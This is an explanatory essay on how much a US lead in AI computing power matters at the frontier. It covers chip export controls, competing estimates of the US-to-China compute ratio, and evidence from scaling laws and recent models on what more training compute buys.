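# Why a US lead in computing power helps frontier AI

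## Compute and the argument for a national lead in it

In AI policy, *compute* means the computing power used to build and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips installed by the thousand in data centres. American firms, above all Nvidia, design the best of these chips, and the United States has several times as much AI compute as China. Since 2022 the US government has tried to preserve that lead by restricting the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Many of the policy researchers who favour the restrictions argue that a lead in compute helps a country at the frontier of AI, meaning among the most capable models of the day. They say it brings better models, more leading companies, and more capacity to do research and put AI to work.

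### What AI chips do

An AI chip combines a processor die with high-bandwidth memory. The die is a small piece of silicon that does the calculations, and the memory, stacked beside it, holds the AI model, its input and its results. A model like the one behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and producing an answer means multiplying and adding them many times. The standard unit for this work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second (FLOP/s).

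Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip commonly used as the standard for comparison, performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Chips run faster on numbers stored in fewer bits, but with some loss of accuracy, so a claim that one chip is five times as fast as another means little unless the number format is clear. Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak speed.

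Companies wire AI chips together into clusters, so a company with weaker chips can compensate by using more of them. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the policy institute RAND, wrote in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that AI training had grown from two chips in 2012 to clusters of hundreds of thousands in 2025. He estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of the Ascend 910C, the best chip from the Chinese firm Huawei, with a larger electricity bill and harder engineering. The debate is therefore as much about each country's total computing power as about whose chip is fastest.

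### Training, research and inference

Training is one of the three main ways companies use compute. The developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts its weights a little at each step. The final training run produces the model a company releases, and researchers measure the run's size by the total FLOP it used.

Research compute is used for work other than the final training run of a released model, such as small experiments, trial versions, machine-written training data and models that are never released. Outsiders tend to underestimate how much compute this work takes. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, judged in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) that leading labs probably now use most of their development compute for internal research and development, and less for training the models they release.

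Inference means running a finished model to produce answers or actions. IFP's 2025 paper on Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, explains that arithmetic speed usually limits training, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the memory and the processor, usually limits inference. The difference matters for export policy because Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, outperforms the H100 at inference despite having roughly a sixth of its arithmetic speed.

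A frontier lab is a company that trains models that perform at or near the best level of the day. US frontier labs include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. China's strongest developers include large technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Whether they count as frontier labs depends on how broadly "near" is defined.

That distance is the *capability lead*, the number of months the other country's best model takes to match a given level of performance. A *compute lead* is the ratio of one country's AI compute to another's. The compute lead can look far larger than the capability lead. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), the technology writer Dan Wang put the American lead at roughly seven times the compute but only six to nine months in models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from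 the same month, gives a ratio of about sixteen and a gap of about six months. The ratios differ so much partly because analysts count different things.

Converting a compute ratio into a lead in months requires an assumption about growth. If China's compute doubled every year, it would need almost three years to reach today's American level from a sevenfold deficit. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a November 2026 analysis from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, similarly measures the lead in months of compute delay, and warns that the gap in model capability is probably narrower. Chinese labs can use methods that American labs have already shown to work. They can also train on the outputs of stronger American models, a practice known as distillation.

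### The setting: controls on chip exports

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of sensitive goods, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. *A Seismic Shift*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called this the most expansive export control action in decades. Washington had previously aimed to stay a few generations ahead, but it now wanted as large a lead as possible. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) details the long back-and-forth that followed. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to fall just under the limits, BIS tightened the rules to cover them in 2023, and Nvidia then released the H20. In 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a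 worldwide licensing system meant to stop China from obtaining compute through third countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule within months. It also blocked the H20 in the spring of 2025, then approved it in August in return for 15% of the proceeds.

In the autumn of 2025 the administration considered and refused sales to China of the B30A, in effect half of Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chip. In December it announced that Nvidia could sell China an older chip, the H200, if the government received 25%. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two thresholds, one for memory bandwidth and one for "total processing performance", a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. The processing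 threshold is 21,000. The H200 scores about 15,800, and the B30A would have scored about 30,000. Exporters must also certify that American customers will face no delays and that shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of what American customers received, which sets no fixed ceiling on the total. No H200s had reached China by April 2026, according to *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), testimony to a US Senate committee. In November 2026 the Bureau extended licensing to chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

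Export controls do not explain the whole American lead. Chinese labs, especially start-ups, also have less money. Brookings notes that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Washington also has not settled what the controls are for. When the H200 rule came out, Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found it unclear whether the aim was to cap China's capability, to slow its advance or merely to shape the conditions under which it develops.

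### What a lead is supposed to buy

IFP published the Blackwell paper in October 2025, while the decision on the B30A was still open. Its analysts estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 31 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China, and that sales of the B30A would cut the ratio to less than four. They also listed the benefits of a large ratio to explain why it matters.

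IFP argues that more compute allows larger or longer training runs, which have generally produced more capable models, so the country with more compute can extend its lead in capability. If most development compute already goes to experiments, a country with several times as much can also explore many more new approaches, including ones that may come to nothing. Each frontier lab needs its own large stock of compute, so a country with a large total can host more labs. With more compute for inference, American companies can answer more queries and use more compute on each one, so that the model reasons for longer before it answers or works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools. This can improve the answer without any change to the weights, so a large stock of chips can raise the quality of AI as well as the quantity.

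In December 2025 IFP restated the list and added that inference becomes an input to the next model if labs increasingly use AI systems to speed up AI research. A lead in total inference compute could then be the key to a larger lead in capability. The gains, which were largely separate in the October version, can now reinforce one another, and the argument depends much more on how well AI performs as a researcher.

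Heim had made a related case that spring, with a different emphasis. He expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025 and thought this would matter less than people feared. He compared countries to manufacturers. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it cannot match the volume of a competitor with ten factories, which spreads fixed costs over far more units and has spare capacity to try new lines. Heim argued that a country short of compute can likewise concentrate its chips on one competitive model, but cannot support a whole ecosystem with several frontier labs, many models in training at once and wide deployment at home and abroad.

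So IFP put first the benefit that Heim relied on least. How much they disagree depends on what share of a country's compute it takes to develop a top model. Suppose one country has 100 units of compute and its rival has 10, which was Heim's rough ratio. If a top model takes 3 units, the rival can match it by using 30% of its compute. If a top model takes 15 units, the rival cannot match it. Heim allowed for this, writing that export controls might eventually have more effect if training clusters kept growing. His forecast of parity overestimated China's progress. Almost two years after DeepSeek's breakthrough model of January 2025, 80,000 Hours still found that the best Chinese models scored about as well as American ones had six and a half months earlier.

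### The premises, and who disputes them

Both versions need four things to be true.

1. The American lead in compute is large.
2. More compute actually produces each of the benefits: better models, more productive research, more frontier labs, and more and stronger inference.
3. The benefits do not quickly leak to the rival.
4. The compute really goes to these uses.

A country's total compute includes chips used to rank videos and place advertisements, and competing firms divide up the rest, so no American lab controls the US total. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) lists as an objection to his own case that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. If the US had seven times China's compute, that lead would be worth much less to an American lab with a tenth of US chips competing against a Chinese lab with most of China's.

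Parrack, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, nonetheless supports the argument. He starts from a ratio of nine to one and holds that the advantage grows as AI improves, because compute can then be turned into AI researchers and workers. Feith, of the conservative Hudson Institute, told the senators that frontier AI increasingly rewards scale in training, experiments and deployment. Anthropic has sketched two futures for 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead and one in which China is close to the frontier, and access to compute does much to determine which one happens. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that tighter controls would hurt, which is a reason to check its reasoning carefully, but not to dismiss it.

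The best-known opponent, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, has a commercial interest because Nvidia wants to sell to China. He objects mainly to the export controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of US technology policy, places him in a camp that expects tighter controls to speed up China's drive for self-reliance and to waste the chance to keep Chinese firms dependent on American compute. CSIS offers some support for this view in *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, which finds that the controls have made limited progress on their main goals while clearly accelerating that drive. One can accept all of this and still think a compute lead is valuable, because the disagreement is over how to keep it.

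Other doubts concern the argument itself. RAND's *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (December 2026) forecasts that discoveries made with AI will spread rapidly to America's rivals. It calls leadership at the frontier "essential but insufficient" unless the government turns it into security and competitiveness in the short window before those discoveries spread. Chinese commentators question whether the frontier is the right thing to compare. The telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang conceded in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, a November 2026 article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, that the gap between the best models could last for quite some time. But he said China could match or beat the United States at making practical AI cheap and widely available. Serving a model to hundreds of millions of people also takes a great deal of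 compute, so a chip shortage would hurt China by that measure too.

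## How large the lead is: chips owned, hosted and used

Published estimates of the American lead in compute range from about 5 to 1 up to 49 to 1, but most are compatible because they measure different things. Some cover all the AI chips a country has accumulated, while others cover only one year's new chips. Some are based on who owns the chips, others on where the chips are or who uses them.

The best-supported estimate of the overall US lead over China in AI compute is about 7 to 1. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The most widely quoted figure, 16 to 1, compares each country's leading labs, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explained in December 2026.

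| US-to-China ratio | What it compares | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Capacity of AI supercomputers | IFP, October 2025 |
| 7 | Compute that has ended up in each country since 2022 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| 16 | Compute available to the top labs in each country | IFP's estimate, in ChinaTalk, December 2026 |
| 31 | New chips in 2026, with no exports to China and no smuggling | IFP, October 2025 |
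| 21 to 49 | The same, depending on the number format | IFP, December 2025 |

The lowest figure comes from counting individual clusters. Surveys such as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI, Georgetown University and the Centre for the Governance of AI, can include only clusters that leave some public trace. The highest figures all describe new chips. China's accumulated stock includes chips its firms bought before Washington tightened export rules, but in a year without imports China adds only the chips its own factories produce.

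### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both count chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), based on peak speed on 8-bit numbers. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so it counts as 1. Nvidia's B300, the top chip of the Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5, Huawei's Ascend 910C as roughly 0.75 and the H20 as 0.15. The measure leaves out memory and how well a chip's software works.

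Memory matters a great deal when a model works as an agent, because each request comes with a long record of earlier steps. Epoch's index for this case estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once, assuming each has 262,000 tokens (word fragments) of earlier material already in memory and about 1,000 new ones to process. On this index, one GB300, a server version of the B300, equals eight H200s. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the combined peak speed of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their combined capacity on the index grew 4.6-fold. Epoch calculates the index from specifications, and in a test with the Chinese model Kimi K3 the GB300 reached only about half the predicted output.

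Even so, H100e probably understate the American lead in running agents, because Chinese firms can get Blackwell chips only by smuggling or renting them. The H20, which is strong at inference, is an exception in China's favour. Chinese firms bought about 1.5 million of them, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), but those chips add only 224,000 H100e to China's total.

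The ratio ranges from 21 to 49 depending on the number format. IFP's figure of 31 uses total processing performance, the measure in the export rules, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. The B300 performs 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers and 5,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 60,000 in 4-bit and 40,000 in 8-bit. IFP used the higher score, while Huawei's chips have no 4-bit mode, so their score stays the same. If everyone calculates in 8 bits, the American total shrinks by a third and the ratio drops to 21. If American firms can use all the extra 4-bit operations, it rises to 49. IFP found in December 2025 that AI companies were not yet using the extra 4-bit speed to train models, so 21 was the more realistic figure for training at the time.

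Poor software lowers the value of Chinese chips further. According to IFP, Huawei's software is prone to faults that are hard to fix, especially in large clusters, and DeepSeek failed to complete a training run after the Chinese government made it work with Huawei. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, also from April 2026, ranks the 910C slightly below the H20 for training, even though its peak speed is about five times the H20's. But DeepSeek has since been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* (November 2026). If the training succeeds, ChinaTalk's ranking may prove too low.

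### From chips owned to chips used

China's share looks smallest when analysts count who owns the chips. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70%, about 14 times as much. Google alone owned the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the world's total, which implies about 20 million worldwide and a little over 1 million for China. Epoch starts from the sales of the main chip designers, including Huawei, and assigns the chips to owners using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates.

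This count leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch estimated separately in *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch first added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100e. Most of that total comes from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. Epoch then allowed for undetected smuggling, with a central guess that investigators find about a quarter of all smuggling. It based that guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. As a check, it estimated the grey market inside China by multiplying the number of resellers by the volume each one handles.

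The two methods gave about 530,000 and 700,000 H100e of smuggled chips, and Epoch's combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding 660,000 to China's legal imports and domestic chips gives almost 1.9 million H100e, or about 9% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Smuggling therefore explains most of the difference between Epoch's estimates that China owns 5% of the world's computing power and hosts 10%. The 10% estimate is based on customs records and estimates of domestic production. IFP's separate estimate that the United States hosts roughly 75% of the world's AI compute supports Epoch's figure for the American share by location.

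Neither ownership nor location shows who uses a chip. According to ChinaTalk, Oracle's site on the Indonesian island of Batam probably serves Chinese tenants. Its chips would then count as American by ownership, Indonesian by location and Chinese by use.

Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad legally, a practice called remote access, until the rule of November 2026. ChinaTalk estimated that month that remote access supplied about a fifth of China's compute, and a third (about 1.2 million H100e) of its compute in clusters large enough for frontier training. Three data centres in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. The Johor and Batam sites together added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026. Chinese labs appear to use these chips for their best work. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found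 signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs.

### How much compute China can use

In April 2026, ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria added up China's sources of computing power, including rented chips, and estimated a total of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Legal purchases from abroad accounted for about 460,000 and smuggling for about 450,000. The remaining two-thirds came from Chinese chipmakers and from renting, and renting was among the hardest parts to estimate.

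His colleague Nick Corvino also got 2.8 million in *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, by estimating how many chips China's AI services and training runs would need. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Corvino estimated that Chinese AI services keep about 237,000 H100e busy at any moment. Assuming that chips serving users are busy 55% of the time, he calculated that 431,000 were installed for this purpose. Adding 128,000 for training brought the total to about 558,000. He then divided by 20%, his estimate of the share of all Chinese AI chips working at a given moment, to allow for chips in transit, in reserve or not yet running.

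But the 558,000 already includes idle chips, so dividing it by 20% allows for idleness twice. Only about 270,000 H100e are running, once training is averaged over the year. Dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million, which is below the bottom of Zakaria's range. The 20% is also little more than a guess, as Corvino acknowledged. With his method, 10% would give 5.6 million and 30% would give 1.9 million. Zakaria's count of chips therefore deserves more weight.

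By October 2026 IFP put China's compute at 4.6 million H100e, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology news site. The figure covers Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and about 1 million H100e rented abroad. IFP expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65% from American-designed chips and 2.8 million H100e from renting. It made that forecast before the November rule, so its rental figure now looks high if the US government enforces the rule. ChinaTalk's November estimates imply a larger 2026 total of around 6 million H100e, a fifth of it from 1.2 million rented H100e.

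A projection from inside China is lower than IFP's estimate, which leaves about 3.6 million H100e in the country. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reported that the market research company IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur projected 2,576.5 exaflops of "intelligent computing power" for 2026. (An exaflop is a million trillion operations a second.) The newspaper didn't give the number format. That is about 1.3 million H100e if the projection refers to 8-bit numbers and 2.6 million if it refers to 16-bit numbers. A market survey could easily miss smuggled chips.

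IDC and IFP both expect China's compute to grow about 1.9-fold in a year, IDC for 2026 and IFP for 2027. The world's stock of compute grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If that difference persists, China's share of the world's compute will shrink even as its supply nearly doubles each year.

### What "16 times" measures

The ratio of 16 that 80,000 Hours gives is too high to be a ratio of national totals. With China at 4.6 million H100e, it would put the American total at about 74 million, which is more than the whole world has. Epoch's world total was about 20 million at the end of 2025, and at 2.6-fold growth a year it would have reached a little over 40 million by October 2026. IFP's forecast of American chip production leads to a similar figure, about 46 million by the end of 2026. Even if the United States had every chip that China did not, the ratio in October would have been only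 about 8 to 1. If the United States had 72% of the world's total, the ratio would have been roughly 7 to 1.

According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimated that the top American labs have access to roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. ServerNews describes the figure as a ratio of compute for training AI. Both descriptions concern resources for developing models, so neither supports applying the figure to the two countries as a whole.

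The ratio between labs can be larger than the ratio between countries if Chinese labs get a smaller share of their country's chips than American labs do. Corvino's estimates are consistent with this. He put surveillance, military uses, recommendation systems and uses he could not identify at about 32% of China's AI compute, though he had little confidence in some of these numbers. American companies also run large recommendation systems, so these uses can be only part of the explanation.

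### New chips and the effect of exports

China's own production is small. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia that year. Without foreign memory, the share could fall to around 1% by 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reached a similar result in *China's AI Chip Deficit* using assumptions that favour Huawei. Even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, its output relative to Nvidia's would fall from 4% to 2%, because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

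Huawei's two main bottlenecks are chip manufacturing and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the equipment it needs to move beyond an older generation of chipmaking. IFP cites estimates that only 5% to 20% of the Ascend chips made in China work, compared with a likely 60% to 80% of Nvidia's Blackwells. According to 80,000 Hours, Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

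Because so little of China's supply comes from its own factories, a modest flow of American chips changes the ratio of US to Chinese computing power a great deal. IFP showed this in October 2025 with scenarios for 2026. It forecast that American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300 chips and Chinese companies 167,000. It assumed American customers would get 75% of the American chips that did not go to China, and allies the other 25%. With no exports and no smuggling, American customers would get 5.17 million, or 31 times China's 167,000.

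If smugglers brought in 4% of American output, about 276,000 chips, the ratio would drop below 12 to 1, but the American total would barely change.

Most of the other scenarios involve sales of the B30A. IFP ran each one under two assumptions. In the first, chipmakers can expand production, so exports add to China's supply without reducing anyone else's. In the second, they cannot, so every chip sold to China is one fewer for American and allied customers.

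| IFP's scenario for 2026 | American chips reaching China | US advantage if output can expand | US advantage if output is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | None | 31 | 31 |
| Ban, with smuggling | 4% of US companies' planned output | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| Limited B30A sales | 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Larger B30A sales | 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Sales by all US chip companies | 45% of their planned output | 1.6 | China ahead by 1.1 |

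The last row is an extreme case, since Google and Amazon mostly rent out their own chips rather than sell them. In December 2025 IFP repeated the analysis for the H200 and estimated that unlimited sales would cut the American advantage to a ratio between a little over 1 and 6.7, depending on Chinese demand and on how much American companies used 4-bit arithmetic.

These ratios describe a single year's supply and would be very different if measured against China's accumulated stock. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, calculated in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* that the maximum allowed exports, 890,000 chips, would raise China's processing power by more than 250% relative to its projected 2026 baseline. The same chips would add only about a third to the stock of 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimated in April, so the 250% makes sense only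 if the baseline is one year's new supply.

None of the large sales had gone ahead by the spring of 2026. Washington had refused the B30A, and Chinese customs officials were told to block the H200, according to AI Central. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, and the Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them.

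The closest of IFP's scenarios is therefore a ban with smuggling, which gives a ratio of 11 or 12 to 1. The real ratio of new compute was probably lower, because IFP did not count two other sources of Chinese compute. Chinese firms rented chips abroad, and in 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI work, according to 80,000 Hours. Nvidia intends those cards for gaming and design, and they fall just under the export limits.

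## Training scale: what more compute buys in a single model

Among models that developers build at about the same time and with similar methods, the one trained with more compute is usually better. But methods improve so quickly that a newer, smaller training run often beats an older, larger one. The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of IFP's first claim for a compute lead, which is that larger training runs produce more capable models. AI companies put the claim more strongly than IFP does. Microsoft told developers in June 2026 that "intelligence is now a function of compute", according to the keynote transcript in Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026).

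### The scaling law

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model processes trillions of tokens of text and code and learns to predict the next token. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts, and is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. Predicting all kinds of text well requires grammar, facts and some of the reasoning behind the text, so a model with a lower loss tends to do better on other tasks.

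Loss falls with compute along a regular curve, which Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a model of that name, writes as:

L = A × C^(−α) + E

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which more compute cannot remove because text is partly unpredictable. A sets the size of the reducible loss, and α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

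Suppose that E is 0.30, that α is 0.15, and that the removable loss is 0.20 after a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

| Training compute (FLOP) | Removable loss left | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.142 | 0.442 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| 10²⁷ | 0.071 | 0.371 |

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the removable loss by the same share, here 29%. Total loss falls by less each time, by 0.058 at the first step and 0.029 at the third, although the third step uses a hundred times as much compute as the first.

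Researchers at OpenAI published the best-known early version of this law in 2020 and advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow together. Developers now use scaling laws to plan training runs. For example, Open Athena, a nonprofit-style open laboratory, began training a model called Marin in September 2026 and published a forecast of its score on a standard test before training finished (*Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026).

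A lower loss is useful only if it brings better performance. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tested this on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, comparing each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. With the developer and release period held constant, ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Among the larger models from major developers, the gain was smaller, from 50% to about 61%.

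On those estimates, a lab that used seven times as much compute as its rival in a single training run would score 60% to 66% where the rival scored 50%. That is a clear advantage, but far smaller than the difference in compute might suggest.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers adjust the model in *post-training*. A growing part of this is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks such as maths or programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. This is how OpenAI's o1 and later "reasoning models" learned to work through a problem at length before answering.

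Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token than pretraining. Pretraining is usually estimated to take 6 × N × T operations, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and T is the number of tokens. About two of the six operations go to making the prediction and four to working out the adjustments to the weights. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts three uses of compute in reinforcement learning: the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reference copy of the model processes the same answers, and the model then trains on them. If the first two steps each take two operations per weight and training takes six, the total is about ten per weight for each token, compared with six in pretraining.

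More compute also improves the results of reinforcement learning, up to a point. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a curve on which a model's success rate climbs towards a ceiling, and shows that the end of a long run could be predicted from its early part. Microsoft AI reported steady gains each time the number of training steps was multiplied by a given factor, over thousands of steps. Larger models also tend to learn more from the same amount of reinforcement learning. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports this for models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, although the 32-billion model was ahead of the 72-billion one at first because it could take more training steps for the same compute. Compute spent on pretraining a larger model can therefore make later reinforcement learning more productive.

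The division of compute between pretraining and post-training has changed quickly. Until about September 2024, most developers spent roughly 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). At that ratio, tripling post-training compute added only about 2% to the total. Epoch cited an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, in which case it would catch up with pretraining in eight months. The leading labs probably now spend a large share of their training compute on reinforcement learning, but they seldom publish the figures.

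### Compute and capability in recent models

The compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch's data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). Its successor, Grok 4, had the largest training run in the table below.

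| Model | Developer and year | Training compute (FLOP) | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI, 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Whole training run |
| Grok 3 | xAI, 2025 | over 10²⁶ | Whole training run |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek, 2026 | about 1 × 10²⁵ | Pretraining |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft, 2026 | about 7 × 10²⁴ | Pretraining |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek, 2026 | about 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Pretraining |
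| Marin | Open Athena, 2026 | about 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Pretraining, as planned |

The last four figures come from applying the 6 × N × T formula to numbers the developers published. DeepSeek (2026), for example, reported that V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights for each token and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. The table leaves out most leading American models because estimates for recent closed models are scarce, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* acknowledged.

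DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro with about a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute, yet V4-Pro is almost certainly the better model. GPT-5 had outscored Grok 4, and DeepSeek found that V4-Pro beat a later version, GPT-5.2, on standard reasoning benchmarks. DeepSeek still judged that V4-Pro trailed the frontier by three to six months. Microsoft has far more compute than DeepSeek but also chose a modest training run. It trained a relatively small model on far more data than is optimal under the 2022 scaling law, because a small model is cheaper to run for users.

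The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) allows comparison of models that were tested on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which gives each model a single capability level and each benchmark a difficulty level. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. The paper fitted these levels to 1,324 scores from 179 models. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

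The 2025 results convert to roughly 134 to 137 on that scale for GPT-4.5 and 146 or 147 for Grok 4. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists about 140 for both GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, and Kimi K2, a Chinese model from July 2025. Both scored higher than GPT-4.5, one of the largest models of its day.

Compute still matters when models differ more widely in the amount used to train them. Epoch AI found that general capability correlates strongly with both training compute and release date. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) likewise found that accuracy on two benchmarks rose with compute, and that newer models beat older ones trained with the same amount.

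### Why GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less compute

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a first for OpenAI's numbered models. Yet GPT-5 was clearly better, scoring 0.56 units higher on Ho and colleagues' scale, about as much as the frontier normally advances in a year.

The main reason was the new form of post-training. Epoch estimated that reaching a given level of performance had once taken about $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, and now took only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch called the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data.

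That explains how OpenAI could use less compute, but it could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and got an even better model. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of trial and error, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and it needs good practice tasks, which people have to design and collect. OpenAI was also under pressure from Anthropic, whose models were better at coding. It therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

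GPT-5 is a counterexample to the rule that the model with the larger final training run is better, but it is weaker evidence against the value of compute in general. Epoch noted that OpenAI's spending on research and training compute was set to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

Epoch expected training runs to start growing again. Scaling up post-training took little compute only because it began so small, and once it makes up much of the total, tripling it takes almost as much compute as tripling the whole run. OpenAI was also adding chips quickly, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. But Epoch also said its forecast could be wrong, because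 developers may run short of good text and good practice tasks. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but the forecast is hard to check because there are few compute estimates for closed models.

### Why large runs need large clusters

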